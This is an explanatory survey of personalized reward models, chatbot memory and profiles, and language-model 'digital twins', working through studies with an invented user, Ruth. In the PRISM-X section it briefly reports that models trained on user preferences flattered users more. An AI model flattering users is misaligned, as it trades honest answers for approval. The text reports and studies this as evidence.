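The partial pooling described so far estimates one number per person, such as how blunt Ruth likes her health news. A reward model has to score any reply to any prompt, and training one on Ruth's choices alone would take far more comparisons than she has time to make. Most personalized reward models use everyone's data to learn how replies differ, and each user's own data only to learn how much each difference matters to that user.

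### Shared scores and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, split the reward into a part that all users share and a part that belongs to one user. A language model first turns a prompt x and a reply y into a long list of numbers, e(x, y), called an embedding. In the simplest version, a matrix V, the same for everyone, condenses this list into K scores. The weights of user u, written w_u, then combine the scores into a single reward:

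r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀVw_u

Only the weights are specific to each user. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers and V reduces them to eight scores, a developer has to estimate eight weights for a new user instead of 4,096. The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which uses a few comparisons to predict how someone would rank thousands of items, assuming that a small number of underlying tastes explains everyone's choices.

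Suppose the two shared scores are warmth and directness (real ones need not have such clear meanings). The softened reply to Ruth's question scores 3 for warmth and 1 for directness, and the blunt reply scores 1 and 3. For a typical user who weights warmth at 0.7 and directness at 0.3, the softened reply has a reward of 2.4 and the blunt one 1.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this user picks the softened reply 69 percent of the time. If Ruth weights warmth at 0.2 and directness at 0.8, the rewards are 1.4 and 2.6, and she picks the blunt reply 77 percent of the time.

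To find Ruth's weights, the developer freezes V and minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry penalty over her comparisons. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If Ruth picks the blunt reply in four out of five comparisons like this one, the best weights are about 0.15 and 0.85. If she picks it all five times, they are 0 and 1, and the model predicts that she will pick it 88 percent of the time. Without LoRe's constraints, five out of five would push the weights toward infinity and the predicted probability toward 100 percent.

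Banning negative weights can prevent the model from representing someone who dislikes a quality that others like. This is easiest to see when V produces only one score, such as warmth. The softened reply is 2 points warmer, so it leads by 2w for a user with weight w. If w cannot be negative, the blunt reply can never come out ahead, even for a user who dislikes warmth. (If the weights must also add up to 1, everyone has a weight of exactly 1 and there is no personalization.) A weight of −0.6 would put the blunt reply ahead by 1.2 and predict Ruth's choices correctly. Adding a second score that is the exact opposite of the first would also work.

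Even with more scores, non-negative weights cannot reverse a preference that all the scores share. If all eight scores rate the softened reply higher, so does every weighted average of them. The model can then match Ruth's preference for blunt news only if at least one score in V favors it, and training is less likely to produce such a score if few people in the data want blunt news.

### Latent variables, prototypes and personas

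*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called VPL, which replaces the weights with a hidden variable, z, that represents whatever makes a user's preferences different. A neural network called an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a range of plausible values for z, and the reward model scores each reply given z. Training favors accurate predictions but penalizes ranges that are far from a common starting point, so the estimate for a user with little data stays near the population, much as in partial pooling.

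Adapting to a new user takes only one pass through the encoder. Lee, Kweon and colleagues timed this step at 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that refit weights (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). They also report a weakness of VPL called posterior collapse. When each user supplies few comparisons, the encoder can give nearly everyone the same z, and the personalization disappears.

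VRF is one of several 2026 successors to VPL. It places each user among a set of shared preference styles and weights each style by how close it is to the user. It also gives more weight to more informative comparisons. For example, if one comparison puts a user at 10 on some scale with a variance of 1, and another puts the user at 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is (10/1 + 0/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 8 instead of the simple average of 5.

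PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, gives each user an ideal point and scores replies higher the closer they are to it. An ideal point can capture a preference for a middle value, such as replies of 300 words, whereas a single weight on length makes longer replies either always better or always worse. In the first version that Bose and colleagues describe, each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model therefore can't accurately represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype.

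A user's preferences can also be described in words. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess which of two replies a user chose and explain why. The method discards explanations that came with wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts the same user's other comparisons. The language model then writes a persona from these explanations. The persona and a few informative examples of the user's past choices go into the prompt of a model that judges new replies.

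Ruth could read and correct such a persona, which she could not do with eight weights. But a correct guess is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with users' own statements of what they wanted from a chatbot. Another AI model judged that personas from the largest model they tried matched the user's own statement 56 percent of the time and a randomly chosen user's statement about 46 percent of the time. The small difference suggests that much of a typical persona would fit many other users.

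Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, object that a fixed persona misses how a person's preferences change between situations. For example, someone may want brevity while driving but like expressive replies in casual conversation. P-GenRM writes a new persona for each situation, turns it into a list of weighted criteria, and scores the replies against them. It can repeat this several times and average the scores, and it can add scores based on the histories of similar users.

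### When individual preferences are learnable

Ruth's weights are useful only if the shared scores measure the right things. Suppose everyone in the training data values warmth and detail equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two scores. If the model rates a reply's warmth one point too high and its detail one point too low, the errors cancel, and these users' choices don't reveal the mistake. The errors would not cancel for Ruth, who wants detail without warmth.

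Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that this kind of diversity is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. The users' weights must together cover every direction in which an error in the shared scores could change which reply is best for someone. If they do, a system that always acts on its current best estimate has a total loss that stays bounded however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of every method in the class Kang considers grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Recruiting a thousand more annotators with the same tastes would therefore help Ruth less than recruiting a few with different tastes.

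The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared scores and that each user's best reply beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption is doubtful for style, where many people are close to indifferent. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of users, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will do well for a new user.

The questions matter as well as the users. For a single weight, the statistical information in one comparison is

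p(1 − p)d²

where d is the difference between the two replies on that score and p is the chance that the user picks the first one. If the choice is a toss-up and the replies differ by 2 points, the information is 1. If they differ by 0.2 points, it is 0.01, so a developer would need a hundred such questions to learn as much. A question whose answer is already nearly certain also reveals little. A long series of comparisons between equally direct recipes would show almost nothing about whether Ruth likes directness.

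*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing questions that maximize information about all of a user's weights at once. In tests on image generation, the method needed fewer comparisons than random selection. The answers came from simulated users and from GPT-4.1-mini standing in for a person, so it remains uncertain how many comparisons the method would save with real people.

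### Results on PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Simulated users are common in this field. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates methods on three widely used benchmarks, all with constructed preferences. Two define users by the aspects of quality they care about. The third, PersonalLLM, defines them by mixing the scores of existing reward models, which is the same structure that LoRe assumes. These tests show that a method can recover preferences of a certain form, but they don't show that real people's preferences take that form.

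PRISM is the main dataset for testing on real people. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries held conversations with several chatbots, many of them about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues combined part of PRISM with votes from Chatbot Arena into PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark covering 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users. It is separate from *Personalized RewardBench*. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons on which five AI judges tended to disagree. The second filter removes easy cases, but it may keep some in which both replies were about equally good.

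Zhang and colleagues ran the main methods on this benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
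| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring and similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |

SynthesizeMe helps an AI judge that has no special training. In Ryan and colleagues' own tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, it beat the best alternative prompt by 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison the user supplied. The examples seem to have mattered more than the personas. With the 70-billion-parameter model, personas alone did slightly worse on both datasets than no information about the user.

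The pooled reward model, a much stronger baseline, beat VPL and PAL by 5 to 10 points, and adding SynthesizeMe to it made little difference. The pooled model had some advantage because it could train on the full datasets, including data from users with too few comparisons for personalization. Still, a developer with such data would do better to fit one model to everyone than to use VPL or PAL as tested here.

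P-GenRM is the only method in the table that beats the pooled model on both datasets, by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM without repeated scoring. The Arena result comes from only 89 test users, and Ryan and colleagues put the margin of error for a pooled model on that dataset at more than 5 points. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores, which could improve its judgment whoever the user is.

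One test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the user's own history matters. When P-GenRM scored replies using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent on PRISM. However, PRISM participants often made several comparisons on the same topic, so a person's history may reflect what they wanted from that conversation rather than their lasting preferences.

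Lee and colleagues found smaller differences on PRISM, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a different selection of the data. The pooled model was right 60.1 percent of the time, VPL 59.2, LoRe 60.0, PAL 60.8 and VRF 61.8. On PersonalLLM's most diverse simulated users, VRF beat the pooled model by 5 points, compared with less than 2 on PRISM.

Language models can often already write a suitable reply, so better scoring would help. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a model write many candidate replies and measured how closely each one resembled text the user had written. The best candidate kept improving as the model wrote more, but general-purpose reward models mostly failed to pick it. A small scoring model given only a profile of the user did as well as personalized reward models fitted to labeled comparisons. However, resemblance to a person's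 own writing is a questionable measure of preference, because someone who writes tersely might still want a thorough explanation from a chatbot.

### How much the users disagree

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the value of personalization depended mainly on the data. It defines the room for personalization as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts people's choices and how consistent those people are with themselves. Personalization therefore can't help if everyone agrees or if nobody answers consistently.

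Two of the three datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, were synthetic. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on nearly every comparison. PersonalLLM has eight simulated users. In the third dataset, TL;DR, five people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each agreed with the group's majority 81 to 87 percent of the time.

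When users strongly disagreed, the choice of method changed accuracy by as much as 36 percent. Li and colleagues' method, which trains a shared model together with a learned representation of each user, performed best overall, beating a separate reward model for every user by up to 6 percent. But on the human data, all the methods performed about equally well except one that looked up similar past choices, which did worse. The large differences therefore come from simulated users whose disagreement the researchers had built in.

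The synthetic data are more useful for showing what happens to a minority. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The pooled model failed for that user, a separate model for that user worked, and the method with the best average accuracy only partly worked. A developer who chose a method by its average accuracy could therefore pick one that does worse for users with minority preferences. Matching new users to the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model.

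Personalization could also damage what the reward model had already learned. After Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on a single user's preferences, its scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent. This too happened with the synthetic users, while the scores stayed about the same with the human data. The result shows that training on one person's choices can make a reward model worse at judging safety, but not how often real users' choices would do so.

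### Removing the user-specific terms

A personalized reward model can beat an ordinary one without learning anything about individuals, because it also trains on new data from the population. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two effects. They write each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is that user's departure from it. The weights can be negative, and a penalty keeps the departures small. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the model into a pooled one, so the change in accuracy measures what the user-specific terms contribute.

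They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset with about 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English, and typically 225. The general-purpose reward model they started from predicted 64 percent of held-out choices correctly, and the method improved on that by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from the shared weights, since removing the user-specific terms lowered accuracy by only about 0.07 percentage points.

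On both datasets, the model fitted to a person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else. Dropping the penalty did not change this, and users with more data did not benefit either, even the 37 who had made at least 250 comparisons. When Eldagla and colleagues allowed only one shared score, only 13 of 1,000 fits gave it a negative weight, which would have reversed the user's preferences entirely.

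They also tested newcomers by fitting the shared parts to 140 users and then adapting the model to 60 others:

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy after adapting to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting the reward model to individual users never helped. The losses are small and mostly within the margin of error, but they are what one would expect from giving noisy answers too much weight.

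This result could mean that the method cannot find individual preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with preferences they had built in. They first created 60 simulated users with different likes and dislikes. On one version of these data, a single shared direction was right 52 percent of the time, and each user's own direction was right 91 percent of the time. Over four versions, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. They then altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, with only 15 comparisons per user.

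But the preference planted in PRISM was very strong, half as long as the typical difference between two replies' embeddings. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a difference between replies typically has about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as the natural variation along such a direction. The test shows that the method would have found two groups with strongly opposed preferences, but as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

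The study also corrects LoRe's published results. LoRe's released code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected reply by its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the reward model it started from. They report that the LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected the published figures. The code had also used the wrong part of the network as its reference reward.

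On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe was right on 99.5 percent of the comparisons used to train it but only 61 percent of new ones, because it had memorized its training data. The formula for splitting a reward is still sound, but Bose and colleagues' original figures are not evidence that it works on real people.

### Why the individual terms added nothing

Too little data per person could plausibly explain the lack of improvement on PRISM. That explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where even users with hundreds of comparisons gained nothing. The Community Alignment test covered about 9,000 held-out comparisons, so an improvement of one percentage point would have meant about 90 more correct predictions. That would have been enough to notice, but smaller gains could have gone undetected. The average could also be near zero if a few unusual users gained a lot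 while many ordinary users lost a little.

These datasets may also contain few stable differences between people, but a comparison of two groups of users is only weak evidence for this. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the 67.2 percent for that half's own direction. Two random halves of a population would agree this closely even if the people within each half differed widely.

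The linear model may be unable to express real differences between users. Its embeddings came from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, so they may have lost details on which people disagree. The model also gives each user a single set of weights for every topic. If Ruth wants blunt news about her own scan but gentle wording for her grandson, her preferences will look inconsistent unless the embeddings distinguish the two situations clearly enough for the model to represent both.

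The survey data that Ahn and colleagues analyzed make this explanation more likely, because most of the lasting differences between people were specific to particular questions. If preferences about chatbots are similar, one set of weights might capture very little of a person's preferences even when those preferences are firm. The gains of about 2 points over pooled models on PRISM by P-GenRM and VRF, neither of which relies on a linear model of frozen embeddings, also support the explanation. But these gains are small and the studies used different selections of the data, so the explanation is far from established.

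For now, a linear model fitted to a few comparisons is unlikely to capture how Ruth wants a chatbot to give her the news. Describing her preferences in words may work better. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to predict users' choices. It predicted 62.4 percent correctly with no information about the user, 64.0 percent with only a persona inferred from the user's past choices, and 64.2 percent with only the user's own instructions for how the chatbot should respond. With both, plus the user's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered, it predicted 66.2 percent correctly.

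## Profiles and memory drawn from conversations

Commercial chatbots already keep written descriptions of their users, which doesn't require retraining the model. The system extracts statements about the user, such as "is a retired nurse", from past conversations. When a new request arrives, it selects the statements that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context, the text that the model reads before replying. Every user talks to the same model, so the model receives what the system has learned about a particular user only as a few lines of text.

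### What current products remember

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It looks for this material only when doing so is likely to improve a reply. When OpenAI launched memory in 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mainly in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and those facts went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer background process that combines information from many chats and revises it over time. After the trip, for example, the process updates the stored entry to say that the user went to Singapore.

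OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. A system could do well on all three and still write a reply that the user likes less than an ordinary one.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. By default, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Unless Ruth changes that setting, Claude should not store her diagnosis, although it could store a general preference for direct answers.

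### Extracting statements about a person

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested all three steps using 550 real conversations from 50 users. For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed statements about each user, and three hired annotators judged whether each statement made sense given the conversations. They found an additional 22 percent of statements problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Across both kinds of conversations, annotators flagged 1,225 of 1,983 statements as uncertain or wrong, though this count seems to include every statement that at least one annotator doubted.

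GPT-5.4 then sorted the flagged statements by type of error:

| Error | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The conversation excerpt does not support the statement |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
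| Not a standalone trait | 6.0% | The statement describes only the immediate task |
| Other | 3.7% | |

The most common error could easily happen to Ruth. If she writes "just tell me straight" about her scan, the system might store "prefers blunt communication" and later draft a blunt message to her grandson. The format encourages this mistake because the study, like many memory systems, defines a user attribute as a stable statement that holds regardless of context. But in the survey data on repeated answers, most of the lasting differences between people were specific to particular questions. "Wants blunt news about her own scans but gentle wording for her grandson" would describe Ruth better, but it fits the definition badly because it depends on context.

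The study also tested a fix in which a small classifier, trained on the annotators' judgments, checks each statement, and the extracting model revises or removes the ones it flags. In a test on 250 statements, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 percent to above 90 percent. The classifier catches about 93 percent of problematic statements, but about 41 percent of its flags are false alarms, so the revision step has to avoid discarding good statements.

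A higher acceptance rate means the remaining statements are better supported, but not necessarily more useful. For example, changing "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation" would satisfy any annotator but would rarely help with a later request.

### Selecting what is relevant

For the second step, the annotators and five language models labeled 3,969 pairings of a statement with a new request by whether the statement should affect the reply. Each annotator answered yes for about 20 percent of the pairings, and the models answered yes for 40 to 60 percent.

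Suppose the system has stored 20 statements about Ruth, and people would consider four of them relevant to her request. At the rates measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the better models on this task, it would select about three of the relevant statements and about six irrelevant ones. In one case, a small model treated the fact that a user was "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

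Having a second model check the selection may not help much, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.60 with one another but only 0.30 with the annotators, who averaged 0.43 among themselves. Searching for statements that resemble the request did even worse. For a scan report, such a search might find that Ruth was a nurse but miss that she hates being managed.

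Training on human judgments made a small model much more selective. The share of its selections that people considered relevant rose from 27 to 61 percent. But the share of relevant statements it found fell from 94 to 67 percent, so it will sometimes leave out an important one.

Selecting too many preferences can also make replies worse. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, found that adding irrelevant preferences to a prompt made models worse at following the relevant one. With even a single relevant preference in the prompt, GPT-4.1 missed 5 percent of the factual questions it had answered correctly without one. Their remedy is to have the model answer first without any information about the user, then adapt the answer. With Llama 3 70B, this reduced the share of replies that were wrong or ignored the preference from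 9.0 to 6.5 percent.

### Writing the reply

In the third step of *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the models received only statements that most of the annotators had marked as relevant, so mistakes from the first two steps could not affect the replies. The annotators compared each personalized reply with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 means no preference. They judged 54.6 percent of the personalized replies to be no better than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, a slight preference for the personalized replies.

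Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of them rated replies higher if they openly mentioned the user's traits, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases made almost no difference to the human ratings. A developer who relied on these judges could end up training a chatbot to remind Ruth that she was a nurse without improving its explanation of the scan for her.

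The study's main limitation is that the annotators judged replies meant for other people. They could say whether a conversation supported "is learning French", but only the user would know whether it was true. They also had to imagine which reply someone with a given trait would prefer. The study then combined their verdicts into a consensus or an average, but the user might disagree with all three annotators.

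### When users judge replies to their own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies to questions they had really asked. The same model wrote both replies, one with access to the person's memories and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories:

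| Instruction for using memories | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory by 48 to 37 percent, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it by 60 to 31 percent. The same kind of profile can therefore help or hurt, depending on how a model uses it.

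The researchers chose the 15 questions per person where memory changed the reply most, so the figures don't describe everyday use, where memory may often make little difference. Automatic judges again overrated personalization. In comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the reply with memory 45 percent of the time, while a language model judge chose it 67 percent and a reward model 81 percent.

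Personalization doesn't seem to become much more useful with longer use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for a third. People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalization, but they rated the chatbot no more useful and its replies no more appropriate than the third group did. Each person used only one version, and the researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small benefit.

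The memory group was also less willing than the third group to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may have caused this.

*PRISM-X* ran a blind comparison with 530 people, in which a model with a description of the user in its prompt scored 3.6 points lower out of 100 than the same kind of model without one. Descriptions that summarized a person's stated preferences and past conversations did about as well as no description, while purely demographic ones did worse. Much of the gap arose because the model with a description wrote shorter replies and people tended to prefer longer ones.

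Training worked better than prompting in this experiment. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences scored 4.3 points above the unmodified model, and one with additional weights for the individual scored 5.8 points above it. Fitting the individual added only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the pooled data. Both trained models also flattered users more.

### Inferring preferences or asking for them

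The case for inferring preferences is that people seldom state them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) argues that most users treat chatbots as tools, so their preferences show only indirectly in what they ask for. The indirect evidence it describes can also lead to wrong inferences, because many users ask hypothetical questions or test what a chatbot can do, which reveals little about what they want.

Even a clear choice, such as Ruth's preference for the blunt reply, doesn't show why the person made it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe a user who would prefer a given reply. GPT-4o rated the best model's descriptions as fitting the choice 91 percent of the time, but a description that fits may not give a particular person's reason. Balepur and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons in specialized areas where models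 infer them less well.

Ruth could give her reason in a sentence. If she writes, "Be direct about my health, because my father's doctors hid his diagnosis from him," the system can work out that she also wants honest survival figures, but it has no reason to be curt with her grandson. A written instruction also avoids the problem of asking her after she has shared the scan.

Participants in *PRISM-X* found methods that use explicit input, such as stated preferences and ratings of replies, more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from other information, with average ratings of 74.2 and 52.5 out of 100. They considered chat history useful but felt that its use gave them less control. These ratings don't measure which method predicts preferences better. In the earlier test of OpenAI's o3 model, stated instructions and an inferred persona predicted choices about equally well.

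Stated preferences may also last. When *PRISM-X* participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed because the statements were general, since almost anyone would endorse a request for accurate and polite answers. A stricter test would also have shown participants someone else's statement and compared how often they endorsed it with how often they endorsed their own.

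Written instructions have limits too. Ruth has to foresee the situations in which they will apply, and "always be blunt" would overgeneralize as badly as anything a model extracted. A chatbot can ask her about situations she didn't foresee when they arise. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore using a remembered, lasting interest in wildlife photography, then asks for the exact free dates and whether the hotel is already fixed, since past conversations could not contain those facts. A chatbot could likewise check its inferences by asking Ruth whether her liking for plain speech also applies to the message she is about to send.

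A profile that users can edit combines inference with asking. The system proposes statements about the user, who knows whether they are true and can correct them. In *PRISM-X*, 47 percent of participants revised their old statements when given the chance, mostly with small changes. They had written these statements themselves, so a profile written by a model might need more correction.

Users can correct only what they can see. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and the list of sources below a reply may not show everything that shaped it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Using synthetic conversations, *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that a condensed history can retain a preference the user had asked the system to forget.

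Ruth might open her profile, find "prefers blunt communication" and change it to "blunt about my own results, gentle with my family". The system still has to select that entry when she asks for help writing to her grandson, and the model has to follow it.

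## Language-model simulations of particular people

ChatGPT or Claude may store a few lines about a user. Researchers have tested "digital twins", which are language models given far more about a real person, such as a two-hour interview or answers to hundreds of survey questions, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The person answers the same questions, so the researchers can check the twin's answers one by one. Companies already sell digital twins for market research, and a reliable one could also help when a patient is too ill to answer.

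### From an interview to a twin

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults for a two-hour voice interview with an AI. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing program of in-depth interviews, and began by asking for the person's life story. The AI added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words, then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

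To create a twin, the researchers prompted an ordinary language model with the person's transcript, an instruction to imitate that person, and up to four new questions. They also tried prompts containing only demographics, a short self-description, or the person's answers to other survey questions.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used a long survey instead. Over three sessions, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, financial knowledge and economic choices. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of them again. The four sessions took about two and a half hours in total. The researchers held back the answers to those 88 questions and gave the model each person's other answers as text. In both studies, every twin was the same model with a different document in its prompt.

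### What the first studies found

Park and colleagues' main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They revised the study in November 2026 and ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5. The twins matched people's answers this often:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
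| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers together, the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points). The interview twins didn't need the whole transcript, and still matched 67.1 percent of answers when the researchers removed a random 80 percent of it.

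One concern is that the interviews might simply contain the survey answers. The researchers dropped 27 overlapping questions from the survey, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't easily check the overlap. Three of the researchers have since cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

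Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were 72 percent accurate, while people repeating their own answers were 82 percent accurate. The twins therefore reached 88 percent of people's own consistency. That sounds close to a perfect copy, but the score gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

A twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5 is scored as 83 percent accurate. Random answers were 59 percent accurate, which is 72 percent of people's own consistency. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and people's own consistency is 100, the twins scored 56. The study also didn't compare the twins with a model given only demographics, so it couldn't show how much of their accuracy came from more detailed information about the individual.

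### Nineteen new studies of the same people

A team led from Columbia University made that comparison. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, whose plans they registered in advance. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in the prompt. The table gives averages over the studies' 164 outcomes (three had no fixed scale, so they don't count toward accuracy):

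| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given a person's full record did not differ significantly in accuracy from models given only demographics. A model given no information about the person was only 0.014 less accurate than the full-record twins.

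A model can score well on this measure while ignoring individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 users rate their wish for blunt news at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while Ruth and 29 others rate it at 6. A model that answers 3 for everyone has an average accuracy of 0.85, but only 0.5 for Ruth.

The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers. If answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins of two randomly chosen people put them in the right order about 56 percent of the time. A coin toss would do so 50 percent of the time. (The model with no personal data scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

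The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order.

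A developer can fairly easily fix errors that are the same for everyone by surveying some real people and subtracting the average error. The low correlation is a more serious problem for personalization, because no such adjustment can reveal which people differ from the rest.

### Two kinds of correlation

Researchers sometimes report a different correlation that makes twins look much better. They take one person at a time and correlate the twin's answers with that person's answers across many questions. A model can do well on this just by knowing what most people answer. In this invented example, the model gives everyone the average answer:

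| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Ruth | Martin | Leila | Model's answer for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies should be accurate | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bad news should come first | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Replies should use emoji | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Replies should be short | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
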